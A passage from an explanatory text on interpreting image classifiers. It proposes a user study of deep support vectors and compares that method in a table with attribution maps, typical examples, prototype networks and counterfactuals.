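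Nobody seems to have tested DSVs with users. A study could show one group DSVs, a second group random training images and a third group heat maps, then ask everyone to predict the network's answers on new pictures, including antlerless deer and antlered moose. The score should count only pictures that the network gets wrong, because otherwise people could do well just by naming the animal. If the DSV group did no better than the random-image group, we would have little reason to prefer DSVs as an explanation, even if they satisfied every KKT condition.

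### Choosing a method

For a decision about one photograph, an attribution map followed by an edit is quicker and easier to check than a DSV search. Typical examples and criticisms show which kinds of deer the training set lacks, without using the network. A team that has not yet chosen its classifier can consider a prototype network. DSVs are most attractive when only the weights are available and nobody has a hypothesis, because the other methods need an input, a training set or a new model.

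| Method | Question it answers | Scope | Access needed | What supports its faithfulness | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vectors selected from the training set | Which training examples account for the weights? | Whole classifier | Weights and training data | The stationarity equation, where training satisfies it | The list may be very long, and a shared feature may have no effect |
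| Generated DSVs | What images are consistent with the weights? | Whole classifier, in principle | Weights | The same equation, but nobody has reported how well it fits | Features can come from priors or false solutions |
| Feature attribution | Which parts of this input contributed to the score? | One prediction | Usually weights; outputs are enough for occlusion | For integrated gradients, contributions add up to the change in score | Can highlight features that the network doesn't need |
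| Typical examples and criticisms | What is common or under-represented in the data? | Data set | Training data | Nothing connects them to the classifier | The same for two classifiers with different rules |
| Prototype networks | Which learned patches does this image resemble? | One prediction and whole classifier | Training data and a new training run | The network computes its scores from the prototypes | People may misread what a patch represents |
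| Counterfactuals and boundary points | What change would alter the decision? | One input or pair of inputs | Outputs; weights make the search faster | The classifier's own output confirms the change | The change may be invisible, unrealistic or mixed with other changes |
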